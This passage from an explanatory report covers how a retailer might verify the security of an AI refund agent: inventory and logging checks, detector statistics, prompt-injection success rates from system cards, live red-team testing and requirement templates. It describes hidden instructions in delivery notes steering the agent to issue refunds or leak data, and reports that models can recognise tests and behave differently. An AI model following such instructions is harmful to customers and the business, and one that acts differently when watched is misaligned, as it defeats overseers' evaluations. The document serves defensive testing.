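The checks on permissions, key rotation, logging and network limits have close counterparts among FedRAMP's indicators. The checks on the model and the prompt are based on its more general indicators for component integrity and version control, and the last check is based on its inventory indicator.

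To check the system prompt, the retailer should read the text its software actually sends. The approved version is stored in a code repository, so a check that reads only the repository would compare the approved prompt with itself. The script has to leave out the parts that change with each conversation, such as the customer's name and the date, or the hashes would never match. It also needs a separate rule for what may appear in those parts, or an attacker could hide instructions there.

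The check on logging needs two independent sources. Suppose the payment company paid 2,000 refunds yesterday at the agent's request, and 1,990 of them have a matching entry in the agent's log. The share logged is 99.5%, and ten payments need an explanation. If the script also took its total from the agent's log, it would report 100% however many refunds were unlogged, because those refunds would be missing from the total too.

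A 30-day limit on key age is a compromise, since a thief could still use a stolen key for 15 days on average. The retailer could rotate keys daily if its software replaces them automatically, but a failed replacement would stop refunds. The check should cover every active key, not just the newest, because issuing a new key doesn't stop a thief from using an old one that still works.

Unregistered AI services are the hardest to find. Employees may connect a new agent to customer data without telling anyone, and the script has to infer this from traces such as a monthly bill from a model provider or network traffic to that provider. If a supplier switches on an AI feature in software the retailer already uses, it may leave neither trace. An empty result therefore doesn't rule out unregistered services, and it is weaker evidence than an empty result from the permissions check.

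### How passing checks mislead

Most of the seven checks produce a percentage or a count, and these figures depend on the inventory. Suppose the inventory lists 50 agents and 49 of them pass the permissions check. The dashboard shows 98%. Then somebody goes through the bills and network logs and finds 20 more agents that teams had built without registering them. Nobody has checked those 20, so the retailer knows of 49 passes among 70 agents:

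$$\frac{49}{50} = 98\% \qquad\qquad \frac{49}{50 + 20} = 70\%$$

The true share could be anywhere from 70%, if all the unlisted agents fail, to 98.6%, if they all pass. It's probably closer to the low end, since a team that skipped registration is likely to have skipped the permissions review too. A manager whose bonus depends on the dashboard's 98% also has a reason not to look for more agents, because finding them can lower the score even though it makes the company safer.

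The retailer can estimate how many agents are missing from its inventory with a method that ecologists use to count animals. It runs a second search that doesn't rely on the inventory. Suppose the inventory lists 50 agents, and the second search finds 35, of which 25 are on the inventory. The inventory then seems to contain about 25/35, or 71%, of all agents. That puts the total at 50 ÷ (25/35) = 70, so about 20 are missing. This works only if the two lists are independent. Both could miss an agent on an employee's private account, for example, which would make the estimate too low.

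FedRAMP has providers generate inventories automatically from authoritative sources, such as the cloud platform's own record of what is running. This removes the delay of updating a list by hand, but it doesn't cover systems outside those sources. In its *Phase 2 Pilot Assessment*, FedRAMP also asks assessors whether a provider's automated inventories are accurate.

Missing data can also look like a pass. A script that searches for forbidden permissions reports success when it gets an empty list, but it also gets an empty list if its password has expired and it can no longer read any permissions. The dashboard would then show a pass until the script regained access. To prevent this, the retailer can allow three outcomes (pass, fail and no data) and alert the owner to the last two. It can also set a minimum number of records, because a query that normally returns 50 accounts and now returns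 none has almost certainly broken.

Even with these safeguards, a check may contain a mistake that stops it from ever failing. Another of FedRAMP's questions for assessors was whether a check would fail if its criterion wasn't met, and whether anybody had tested or observed this. Once a month, the retailer can test this by having an engineer give a dummy agent a permission it shouldn't have and record whether the alert arrives and how long it takes. This also shows whether the alert still reaches a person.

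A setting can match its approved value and still fail to prevent a loss. If the approved limit and the live limit are both €100 per refund, the check passes. But an attacker who gets the agent to issue 50 refunds of €99 still takes €4,950, because the retailer never set a limit per customer or per day. The network check has a similar weakness. The agent needs an email service to send confirmations, so the service's address is on the approved list. If a hidden instruction makes the agent email a customer's order history to a stranger, the data leaves through an approved destination. Validating the firewall in FedRAMP's sense wouldn't reveal the problem, since the firewall blocks everything it was configured to block. A person has to compare the approved list with the ways an attacker could cause a loss, because no query makes that comparison.

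For a rented model, the version check is the weakest of the seven. The retailer has no model file to hash, so it can only check the version label that the provider puts in each reply. A match shows that the provider reports the same version as before, but the provider could change the model, its filters or its hardware without changing the label. Outsiders can detect signs of such changes, as Chauvin and colleagues did, but can't easily confirm them. The retailer can request a dated version if the provider offers one, because a general name such as "latest" may point to a different model next month. It can also require the provider by contract to announce changes. FedRAMP suggests contractual notification as one way to learn of vulnerabilities in third-party software. Stored test requests add some evidence about behaviour, but none of these measures lets the retailer inspect the model itself.

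### Security rules as code

Researchers have tried to go beyond single checks by turning whole sets of requirements into rules a computer can apply. In one approach, a team writes its legal and security requirements in a machine-readable form, and a program called a policy engine compares them with a system's settings and test results. For instance, the engine would block the release of a new version of the refund agent that lacked an approved prompt.

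Research on mechanisms for monitoring, auditing and controlling AI systems still consists mostly of designs. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of these mechanisms. Many proposed an architecture or a prototype, and fewer tested one in realistic production conditions or over a long period. The mechanisms also rarely connected what a monitor detects with the person who has to respond and the evidence an auditor needs later. The 44 studies are a rough sample, because the field's boundaries are unclear and the two reviewers often disagreed at first about which papers belonged in it.

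*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) describes one of the more complete systems. It uses ATLAS, a public catalogue of AI attack techniques and countermeasures maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. An assessor examines material such as deployment settings, scan reports and lists of software components, and scores each control from 0 (weakest) to 3 (strongest) using written criteria. The software combines these scores into a strength for each ATLAS countermeasure, then uses those strengths to calculate a feasibility level for each attack technique. This level also runs from 0 to 3, and a higher level means the technique is easier to carry out. The level isn't a probability, and the framework does not predict how often attacks will happen.

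The researchers proved several properties of the rules for every possible combination of scores. One is that the software always produces a result within the allowed range. Another is monotonicity. If $s$ and $s'$ are two sets of control scores, and every score in $s'$ is at least as high as the matching score in $s$, then

$$F_t(s') \le F_t(s)$$

where $F_t$ is the feasibility of attack technique $t$. In other words, strengthening a control never makes an attack look easier. This may sound obvious, but a large set of hand-written rules can easily break it by accident, and a company would then see its rating get worse after an improvement.

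Huang and colleagues tried the framework on fixed copies of five open-source AI projects. In the main experiment, they raised selected controls to the top score of 3 and reran the rules. An overall index of feasibility and impact fell from 198 to 184 (7%) in KServe, a platform for serving models, and from 324 to 266 (18%) in the Cassava Example project. The number of techniques at the lowest feasibility level rose from two to nine in KServe and from zero to nine in vLLM, a program for running language models. The worst-case risk did not change because it depended on controls outside the selected group. The researchers also made real changes to copies of the projects, such as adding security scans to the build process, to confirm that engineering work changes the ratings.

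In the main experiment, the researchers entered better scores without improving the projects themselves, and the index fell as it should under the rules. This is a useful test of the rules, but it can't show that an attack on KServe would become any harder. The framework is also repeatable only after a person has assigned the scores, so two assessors who interpret the same scan report differently will get different results for the same software.

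The larger limitation for the retailer is that the data comes from a copy of a code repository, which contains the settings developers intended to use. The running agent may have a different prompt, an extra permission or a key that nobody has replaced since spring. The rules would be more useful to the retailer if it applied them to readings from production and never counted a missing reading as a 3.

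## Can resistance to attack be measured in a live system?

The retailer can't tell from the refund agent's settings how often a hidden instruction would get past the model. It has to estimate the rate from attacks, but production provides few usable examples. Real attacks are rare among the 100,000 daily conversations. They are also unlabeled and hard to spot, because an attacker tries to make a delivery note look like any other and a successful attack may leave only an ordinary-looking refund.

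The greater difficulty is that an attacker whose approach fails will try a different one, so last week's attacks are a poor guide to next week's. A sample of harmless conversations represents future ones fairly well because customers ask much the same questions from week to week.

### Three rates and the problem of rare attacks

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It means little unless the testers also report which attacks they used, how many attempts they allowed against each target, what the attacker knew, and which protections were switched on. For the refund agent, they should count successes from the payment system's records, because the agent may say it has issued a refund without calling the tool, or call the tool without mentioning it.

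Two other rates describe a detector, such as a filter that reads each conversation for signs of an attack. The miss rate is the share of attacks the detector fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless events it flags. A missed attack can still fail, because the model may ignore the hidden instruction.

A detector can have good rates and still produce mostly false alerts. Take a day on which ten of the 100,000 conversations contain an attack, and a detector that catches 90% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 0.5%:

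$$10 \times 0.90 = 9 \text{ true alerts} \qquad\qquad 99{,}990 \times 0.005 \approx 500 \text{ false alerts}$$

About 509 alerts arrive each day, of which nine, or one in 57, are real. Reading them all at five minutes each would take staff 42 hours a day. If the detector blocked conversations automatically, it would stop the nine attackers but also interrupt 500 innocent customers.

A detector that caught every attack would add only one true alert. For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, roughly one fifty-fifth of its present value. The retailer could instead run the detector only on conversations where the agent tries to issue a refund. If there are 2,000 of these a day, including all ten attacks, the detector would raise nine true alerts and about ten false ones. However, it would no longer look for attacks with other aims, such as obtaining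 a customer's address.

Staff who read all 509 alerts learn how many were real, but not how many attacks the detector missed, because those are among the 99,491 conversations that nobody opened. The retailer therefore needs to make its own attacks, so that it already knows their labels.

### How many failed attacks are enough

Suppose testers make $n$ independent attempts against the agent, each with the same chance $p$ of success. The probability that every attempt fails is $(1-p)^n$. For a success rate of 1%:

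$$0.99^{298} \approx 0.0500 \qquad\qquad 0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495 < 0.05$$

The first value is just above 0.05, so 299 is the smallest number of attempts that brings the probability below 5%. If the true rate were 1% or higher, 299 failed attempts in a row would occur less than one time in 20, so statisticians treat such a run as support for a rate below 1% at 95% confidence.

The same reasoning gives the number of attempts for any other limit:

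$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

To support a success rate below one in 1,000 attempts, testers need 2,995 failed attacks in a row. If any attack succeeds, they need more attempts to support the same limit. For example, supporting a rate below 1% with one success takes 473 attempts in total.

A rate below 1% can still be too high, because attackers can try again. With a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

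$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Ten attacks a day amount to 3,650 a year. At the much stricter rate of one success in 1,000 attacks, the retailer should expect between three and four successes a year, and the chance of a year with none is under 3%.

### What AI companies report

AI companies publish prompt injection results in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. Anthropic published detailed results for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The table gives results with and without protection specific to prompt injection. For coding and computer use, this protection consists of probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. For browser use, it also includes a second filter on the model's actions.

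| Task | Attacks | Attempts per scenario | Success without protection | Success with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, tool use and computer use (37 scenarios) | A fixed set of 1,804 | 1, 10 and 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% chance of at least one success | Not reported |
| Coding (40 scenarios) | An automated attacker trained on these scenarios | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
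| Coding (the same 40) | A stronger version of that attacker | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| Computer use (14 scenarios) | An automated attacker trained on these scenarios | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
| Browser use (110 scenarios) | Attacks first developed against an older model | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | No successes |

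The fixed set comes from a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan created with model developers and two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Gray Swan also ran the test. The benchmark's scenarios include unintended financial transactions. The tool-use scenarios are the closest to the refund agent's work, and in those no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%.

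Gray Swan collected the attacks in public competitions, and Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets in those competitions, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals. This makes the comparison between models fair, but the figures don't measure how well a model resists attackers who study it and tailor their attacks to it.

In coding, the stronger attacker raised the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 56.87% in the same 40 scenarios. For Claude Opus 5, the share rose from 2.68% to 90.93%, so a retailer choosing between the two models by the older figures would have picked the one that did worse against the stronger attacker. Anthropic describes this test as highly permissive, since real attackers can't train on the exact system they will attack, and they risk detection each time they try.

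How well a filter works also depends on the model it protects. Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut successful attacks by more than three-quarters on Fable 5.1 but by only about a fifth on Claude Sonnet 5 with extended reasoning. The retailer therefore can't reliably estimate its own agent's attack success rate by multiplying a filter's published miss rate by a model's published success rate.

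The model named in a test result may not be the one that answered every request. When a safety classifier judges a request to be about hacking, Anthropic's system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. If those requests were independent attempts, they would support a success rate of about 0.1% or less, but they aren't a fair sample of the attacks because the classifier had already diverted the rest.

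Changes to a test can change the result as much as changes to the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave the attack success rate against Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark as 2.0% after 15 attempts. In the September card, the rate is 4.8%, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports. Gray Swan also found that some runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had used extended reasoning because a default setting had changed, so anyone who relied on those labels had evidence about a different configuration.

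Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. However, Opus 5.5 refused openly malicious requests from its own user less often than any other model in the comparison. Resistance to hidden instructions and refusal of harmful requests are separate properties, and the refund agent needs both because its customers include fraudsters who make harmful requests directly.

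Other companies publish less. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported success rates of about 0.05% for attacks typed directly into the chat and 3.77% for attacks through tools and outside content. The refund agent faces both kinds of attack, so the lower figure alone would understate its risk by a factor of about 75. TechRepublic noted that neither figure is the probability of a breach in production. OpenAI later found GPT-6 Astra more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that OpenAI had published a single score for GPT-5.5, with no results for repeated attempts, and that Google had published no prompt injection evaluation for its Gemini 3 models. A buyer can't compare these figures with each other or apply them to a later release.

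### When attempts are not independent

Both the 299-attempt bound and the 63% figure assume that every attempt has the same, independent chance of success. This assumption failed badly in Anthropic's published test with the older coding attacker, where 9.26% of attempts succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 9.26% chance, the probability of a scenario withstanding all 200 attempts would be about four in a billion, yet nine of the 40 scenarios did so. Attacks succeed often in some situations and rarely or never in others, so the average success rate doesn't accurately describe either kind of situation.

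The same pattern appears as attackers get more attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. For Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, VentureBeat reported a success rate of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, a level that independent attempts would have passed by the eighth.

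This clustering makes repeated attacks less successful than the simple formula predicts, but it also makes a clean test result less informative. Suppose testers make 300 attempts, using ten wordings 30 times each. If one wording fails once, it will probably fail the other 29 times too. A standard correction from survey statistics converts the attempts into an equivalent number of independent ones:

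$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of attempts per wording, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of attempts that share a wording, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With $m = 30$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the 300 attempts are equivalent to about 19 independent attempts. If all of them fail, they support a success rate below about 14%, rather than the 1% bound that 300 independent attempts would support. With $\rho = 1$, they are equivalent to ten, and the bound rises to 26%. Testers can't estimate $\rho$ from a test with no successes, because every outcome is the same, so they have to assume a value or take one from earlier tests.

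Counting scenarios instead of attempts is more cautious and much easier to defend, because it doesn't assume that attempts within a scenario are independent. In Anthropic's browser test with protection on, all 1,100 attempts in 110 scenarios failed. If every attempt were independent, this result would support a success rate below 0.3%. Counted by scenario, it supports only the claim that an attacker with ten attempts succeeds in fewer than 2.7% of such scenarios.

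Neither way of counting accounts for attackers' freedom to choose their attacks. A confidence bound applies to the population of attacks the testers sampled, and nobody can sample attacks that have not been invented yet. Attackers who adapt to a defence do better than fixed test sets suggest. Anthropic also warns that a model can resist established attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones.

### Testing the agent in production

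The retailer can run test attacks on the live agent. Testers open dummy customer accounts, place dummy orders and put instructions from an approved set into the delivery notes. If the agent follows one, it sends the refund tool a request to pay a test card. The payment gateway recognises the card, records the request and pays nothing.

The testers know which conversations contain attacks, so they can calculate the attacks' success rate against the whole live system and the detector's miss rate. The test also covers anything a copy of the system might lack, such as a recent prompt change. The estimates are still rough. If the detector flags 90 of 100 planted attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 6% to 17%.

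Planting more attacks narrows that interval only if they differ from one another. It also takes time. At 30 planted attacks a day, the retailer needs 100 days to make the 3,000 or so attempts required to test a limit of one in 1,000, and it may change the prompt or the tools several times in that period. Srivastava (2026) proposes *R-BED*, a method for evaluating AI systems in which organisations attach to each piece of evidence the exact configuration they tested, an expiry date and the components the result depends on. Changing a component then invalidates only the results that depend on it. If the retailer rewrites the system prompt, it has to repeat its injection tests but can keep the result that the payment gateway rejects unknown accounts. Srivastava presents this as a specification and has not tested whether it improves decisions.

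Replay is better suited to measuring the false alarm rate. The retailer records real conversations, removes personal data and runs them through a copy of the agent whose tools only simulate actions. If a new detector raises 510 alerts on a replay of 100,000 conversations, its false alarm rate is about 0.5%, even if nobody has labelled the conversations. Ten unknown attacks among them could change that figure by no more than about 0.01 percentage points.

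Replay is limited because a recorded customer can't respond to what the new version says. If the new version asks for an order number where the original offered a refund, the customer's next recorded message no longer makes sense. A recorded attacker can't change tactics either, so replay is a weak test of how well the new version would resist someone trying to get past it.

The retailer can hire expert attackers to test the agent every few months and after major changes. They read the agent's answers and adjust their attacks, as a criminal would. One success proves that an attack exists, and the route they took shows what to repair. The share of their attempts that succeed is a poor measure of resistance, though, because they drop approaches that look hopeless and concentrate on promising ones. The time they need to succeed is more useful. If one team took three hours in March and an equally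 skilled team with the same access took nine days in September, the agent has probably become harder to attack. If a team fails, the retailer knows only that this team found no successful attack in the time it had.

The retailer can detect credential theft by planting decoys, such as a key that opens nothing, where an intruder would look. No legitimate process uses the key, so an alert from it is far more likely to be real than one of the detector's 509 alerts. The retailer can also watch for the key in the agent's outgoing messages, since its appearance there would show that somebody had made the agent disclose data. Decoys don't yield a rate, because nobody knows how many intruders never touched them. A year without an alert could mean that no one got in or that the intruders looked elsewhere.

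Human review of randomly chosen conversations can find kinds of attack that no tester planted and no detector recognises. But attacks are rare, so staff have to read many conversations to find one. If they read 1,000 of the 100,000 conversations, there is about a 90% chance that they will see none of the day's ten attacks. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they would have to read about 26,000. Reviewing refunds is more efficient. If staff examine 500 of the day's 2,000 refunds at random, they have a one in four chance of picking any particular wrongful refund. They still have to recognise it, and a refund obtained by a hidden instruction may look reasonable until they open the delivery note.

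### Keeping live tests harmless

A live test needs limits that hold even if the agent behaves worse than the testers expect. The retailer should enforce them outside the model, because the test checks whether the model obeys instructions. The payment gateway can block payments to test cards, and the refund tool can reject requests from dummy accounts that concern real customers' orders. Testers should confirm that both barriers work before they plant anything. They should also block routes from the test to other companies' systems, because in 2026 cybersecurity tests by several AI companies reached real systems.

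The test plan should list the accounts, dates, attacks and maximum number of attempts, and the owner of the refund agent should approve it. The plan should also set conditions for stopping the test, for example if the agent touches a real order or customers get slower replies. An engineer with access to the emergency stop has to be on duty throughout. The retailer should check that its contract with the model provider permits such tests, because the provider may not be able to tell a planted attack from a real one.

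If the duty staff know that a test is running, they will respond faster than usual, and the result will overstate their normal performance. Secrecy therefore helps, but at least one person who can see the alerts must have a list of the planted attacks. Otherwise staff may shut down the agent over a test or, worse, dismiss a real attack because they assume it is one. The list should identify each planted attack by its exact order number, so that nobody can dismiss an alert just because a test was under way.

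Afterwards, the testers should delete the planted notes, because an instruction that is harmless today could work against a new tool next year. They should also remove the dummy conversations from business statistics and from any data the retailer uses to train its models. Replayed conversations need the same access restrictions as the customer records they came from.

### Models that recognise a test

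Planted attacks help only if the model treats them as it would treat real ones. Some models can tell when they are being tested, as participants heard at the NIST workshops, and developers have since published more evidence of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses cases in which the model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. When Anthropic's researchers examined the internal activity of the model behind Fable 5.1, they found signs that it recognised evaluations without mentioning them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

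If a model recognises planted attacks as tests, the measured success rate can be far too low. Suppose a model recognises 60% of planted attacks and resists all of those, but follows 1% of the instructions it takes to be real. The measured success rate is 0.4%, less than half the 1% that real attackers would achieve. Of 299 failed attempts, only about 120 would be informative, and they would support an upper bound of 2.5% instead of 1%.

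A test may also make the agent look less secure than it is. A model that concludes the situation isn't real could issue a refund that it would deny a real customer. The retailer therefore can't assume that its test results are a worst case or a best case.

OpenAI draws a similar conclusion about its alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended. It states that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This applies at least as much to prompt injection, where an attacker looks for the settings the tests left out.

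A model is less likely to recognise a test in production, because the planted order sits among real prompts, tools and traffic. A customer called "Test User", an order for one cent or a burst of attacks at three in the morning can still reveal the test. Testers can make planted orders resemble real ones in price, timing and wording, and store any test label in the payment gateway, where the model never sees it. They can't inspect a rented model's internal activity, so they have to rely on the provider to report whether it recognises tests.

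### Success rates or hard limits

Security specialists disagree about whether a low attack success rate can support a claim that an agent is secure. The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 might have solved prompt injection in browsers, after no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios, but noted that OpenAI had conceded the previous December that the problem might never be fully solved. In August 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

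Schneier wrote that before the models in these tests existed, and attack success rates on the published benchmarks have fallen far since then. But the sceptics' case doesn't depend on any particular rate. A language model receives its standing instructions and the customer's text as a single stream of tokens, so it can't guarantee the separation of commands from data that stops database software from executing a customer's name as a command. The number of texts an attacker could write is also practically unlimited. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is useful evidence that the failure rate for scenarios of that kind is below about 2.3%, but it falls far short of guaranteeing that every attack will fail.

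A lower attack success rate forces attackers to try more often, which takes them more time and gives the retailer more chances to notice. This is a good argument for measuring the rate if somebody acts on the alerts, but a much weaker one if nine true alerts a day are mixed in with 500 false ones.

The alternative is to limit what the agent can do. Srivastava gives the example of a check on the company's own server that rejects refunds above a limit, whatever the model writes. Testers can verify such a check almost as easily as a setting. With a limit of €100, a request for €101 must fail every time, regardless of what a delivery note says.

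Srivastava's formula for expected loss shows how success rates and limits fit together:

$$E[L] = P(F) \times P(H \mid F) \times E[S \mid H, F]$$

For the refund agent, $F$ is the event that it follows a hidden instruction, $H$ is the event that harm results despite the other controls, and $S$ is the size of the loss. An attack success rate that counts every obeyed instruction estimates $P(F)$, while hard limits reduce the other two terms, which cover the probability of harm and the size of the loss.

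Suppose the agent follows the instructions in 1% of 3,650 attacks a year, the controls stop half of the resulting refunds, and the rest average €80 each. The retailer loses about €1,460 a year. If attackers find a method that works on the agent half the time, the loss rises to €73,000. A limit of €100 per refund and one refund per attack caps the loss from 3,650 attacks at €365,000, even if the agent follows every one and no other control works.

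Unlike a success rate, that ceiling doesn't depend on any assumption about the model. But it is very high, and it would rise if easy refunds attracted more attackers. A cap on the agent's total daily refunds would help, but it has to leave room for legitimate ones. If 2,000 legitimate refunds of €40 cost €80,000 on a normal day, a cap of €100,000 still leaves €20,000 a day for thieves. Some losses, such as a customer's address sent to a stranger, have no amount to cap. So the retailer needs the limits to contain the worst case, and the success rate to judge how often losses will occur within those limits and whether an update has made the agent easier to attack.

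Testers can avoid most of the difficulties with measuring the model when they estimate $P(H \mid F)$, because they don't have to persuade the agent of anything. They can assume that the attacker already controls it, as Lynch recommends for choosing an agent's tools, and send the refund tool the requests that a hijacked agent would send: a refund above the limit, a second refund for the same order, or a payment to a card that didn't make the purchase. The model takes no part in these tests, so its ability to recognise tests doesn't affect the results.

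## How is a requirement written so that it can be verified?

A tester can use a €101 request to check the refund tool's limit only if someone has written down that the limit is €100. Standards often leave companies to write down such specifics themselves. Requirements engineering, the discipline of stating what a system has to do, had methods for doing this before language models existed.

### Wording with one meaning

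The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148:2018 lists nine characteristics of a well-formed requirement, summarised in *ImReq* (Inthongsuk, Balee and colleagues, 2026). Three matter most for verification. A requirement is unambiguous if it has only one interpretation, singular if it states exactly one capability, and verifiable if inspection, analysis, demonstration or a test can confirm that it has been met.

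The requirement "The agent shall process refunds safely and promptly" has three problems. "Safely" could refer to fraud, privacy or payment errors, the sentence contains two demands, and there is no agreed result that would pass a test. A retailer could replace it with two requirements, "The refund tool shall reject orders belonging to another customer" and "Approved refunds shall reach the customer's bank within three days." Testers could then record that an agent met the first and missed the second, rather than argue over whether it met the original requirement.

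A requirement can be clearly worded without being useful. A reader can judge six of the nine characteristics from the requirement's wording alone, but needs to know the project to judge whether it is correct, feasible and necessary. For example, "The agent shall reply in fewer than 300 words" is singular and easy to verify, but it doesn't protect against fraud.

The Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS) supplies sentence patterns for requirements. Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues developed it at the engine maker Rolls-Royce and published it in 2009 in *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*. Every sentence follows the same order: any preconditions, any trigger, the name of the system, the word "shall" and the system's response. This order gives five patterns, shown here with examples for the refund agent.

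| Pattern | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always active | The *system* shall *respond* | The refund tool shall record the order number of every refund |
| Event-driven | When *trigger*, the *system* shall *respond* | When the agent requests a refund, the refund tool shall check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer |
| Unwanted behaviour | If *trigger*, then the *system* shall *respond* | If the agent requests more than €100, then the payment gateway shall reject the request |
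| State-driven | While *in a state*, the *system* shall *respond* | While the emergency stop is on, the payment gateway shall reject every request from the agent |
| Optional feature | Where *a feature exists*, the *system* shall *respond* | Where the agent can redirect parcels, the order system shall ask the customer for a code before each change |

Mavin and colleagues gave unwanted behaviour its own pattern because, in their experience, early requirements often leave it out. Much of security is about such behaviour. The patterns also require the writer to name the component that has to respond. In the third example, that component is the payment gateway, so the tester knows to send the request there and can leave the model out of the test.

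EARS has no place for a threshold or a method of verification, and one of the team's own rewrites lacks both. A European aviation regulation required engine makers to show, by tests or analysis, that an engine's control system doesn't create unacceptable oscillations in thrust or power. In the EARS version, the system "shall not cause unacceptable thrust or power oscillations". This is much shorter, but it still gives no number for "unacceptable", and it omits the requirement for tests or analysis.

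### Blanks, statements and ratios

Security catalogues can supply what EARS leaves out. Dormant accounts are a good example because an old contractor's account with access to the refund tool is an easy target for thieves.

NIST's SP 800-53 leaves some values in its controls blank for organisations to fill in. For example, one control requires them to disable an account within a certain period once it has been inactive for a certain time, and they must set both values. A blank is more useful than a word like "promptly" because anyone can see that a decision is still missing.

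The companion volume, SP 800-53A, has determination statements for this control. Two concern whether the organisation has defined the periods, and another concerns whether it disables inactive accounts within the time it chose. Leaving a period undefined is therefore a separate finding.

Version 8 of the CIS Controls, published by the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit, calls for companies to delete or disable accounts after 45 days of inactivity. The CIS Controls Assessment Specification breaks each safeguard into inputs (the data an assessor needs), operations (what to do with the data), measures (the resulting counts) and metrics (ratios of those counts).

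A written formula matters because the same accounts can produce very different percentages. Suppose the retailer has 400 accounts, of which 20 have been inactive for more than 45 days, and it has disabled 17 of those 20:

$$\frac{17}{20} = 85\% \qquad\qquad \frac{400 - 3}{400} = 99.25\%$$

The first ratio is the share of dormant accounts that the retailer has disabled. The second is the share of all accounts that are either active or disabled, and it would be 95% even if the retailer had never disabled any. A manager who could choose the formula after seeing the data would be tempted to report the second.

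### Evidence that patterns help

Mavin and colleagues tested EARS on the part of the aviation regulation that covers engine control. They rewrote 36 requirements as 47 and cut the average length from 36.9 words to 25.6. The total length fell by only about 9%, so much of the drop in average length came from splitting long requirements. Of the eight kinds of problem they counted before and after, five disappeared, including untestability and omissions, while ambiguity, vagueness and wordiness became less common.

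This evidence is weak because the team developed its rules on the same text it used to evaluate them. The team also acknowledged that judging vagueness is subjective and that it couldn't know whether other requirements were still missing. In Jama Software's *Adopting EARS Notation to Improve Requirements Engineering*, Mavin recalled that the first paper claimed only that the method "appears to work" on some requirements for a jet engine.

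A larger comparison had similar results. Großer, Rukavitsyna and Jürjens (2024) scored 1,764 requirements in seven categories of quality. The set contained 249 free-text originals from five projects and versions of them in five template systems. Four of the systems had only positive effects compared with free text, and the effects were similar in size overall. *Benchmarking Requirement Template Systems* (Großer, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2025) included EARS among its five systems and found no conclusive favourite. The journal article of the same name adds a user experiment with 43 participants, mostly students, which showed that people need substantial training before they can use templates.

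The study closest to security tested a catalogue of templates for writing non-functional requirements, which state how well a system must do something. *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification*, a review by Darif, El Boussaidi and colleagues (2026), reports that in an evaluation with 107 participants, the templates led to requirements that were more complete, clear and verifiable, and that took no longer to write. Keeping the catalogue up to date took little effort only once it had matured, which took time.

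Templates can also hide a loss of meaning. Ebrahimi Salari, Enoiu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Investigation of Requirements Engineering and Testing Utilizing EARS Notation*, gave ten engineers, researchers and managers a ten-minute tutorial and asked them to rewrite three requirements. One was that only authorised devices may connect to an industrial network. Between them, the participants used four of the five EARS patterns for it, and several complained that the original was incomplete. One asked what should happen if a device isn't authorised.

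The researchers then based their tests on a version that read, in essence, "When the device is authorised, the system shall grant access." A network that admits every device meets that requirement, because the rewrite dropped the word "only". The researchers also tested an unauthorised device, which their rewritten requirement didn't call for, but a contractor paid to meet that requirement might skip this test.

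Inthongsuk and colleagues built a language-model tool that checks a requirement against all nine characteristics and suggests a better version. They showed ten practitioners the same ten requirements in three versions, with the sources hidden. The version from the tool's default model ranked first in 74 of the 100 comparisons, a version from a second model in 25, and the original in one. These rankings measure which version the practitioners preferred, not how many defects it contained. They also forbid the model to add numbers that the original lacks. This is sensible because the model would otherwise invent the retailer's risk tolerance, but it means the tool can't supply a missing threshold.

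Evidence across the field is limited. Of the 133 studies that Darif and colleagues reviewed, 25% reported no validation and 35% only worked through examples, while 24% used industrial case studies. *A Second Look at the Impact of Passive Voice Requirements* (2024) describes a field with many rules about good requirements but little empirical evidence that the rules matter. The studies described here suggest that templates tend to make requirements clearer and more complete, but none measured whether clearer requirements lead to fewer security failures. The better reason to use a template is that an empty field is easier to notice than a missing clause in a paragraph.

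### A template with ten fields

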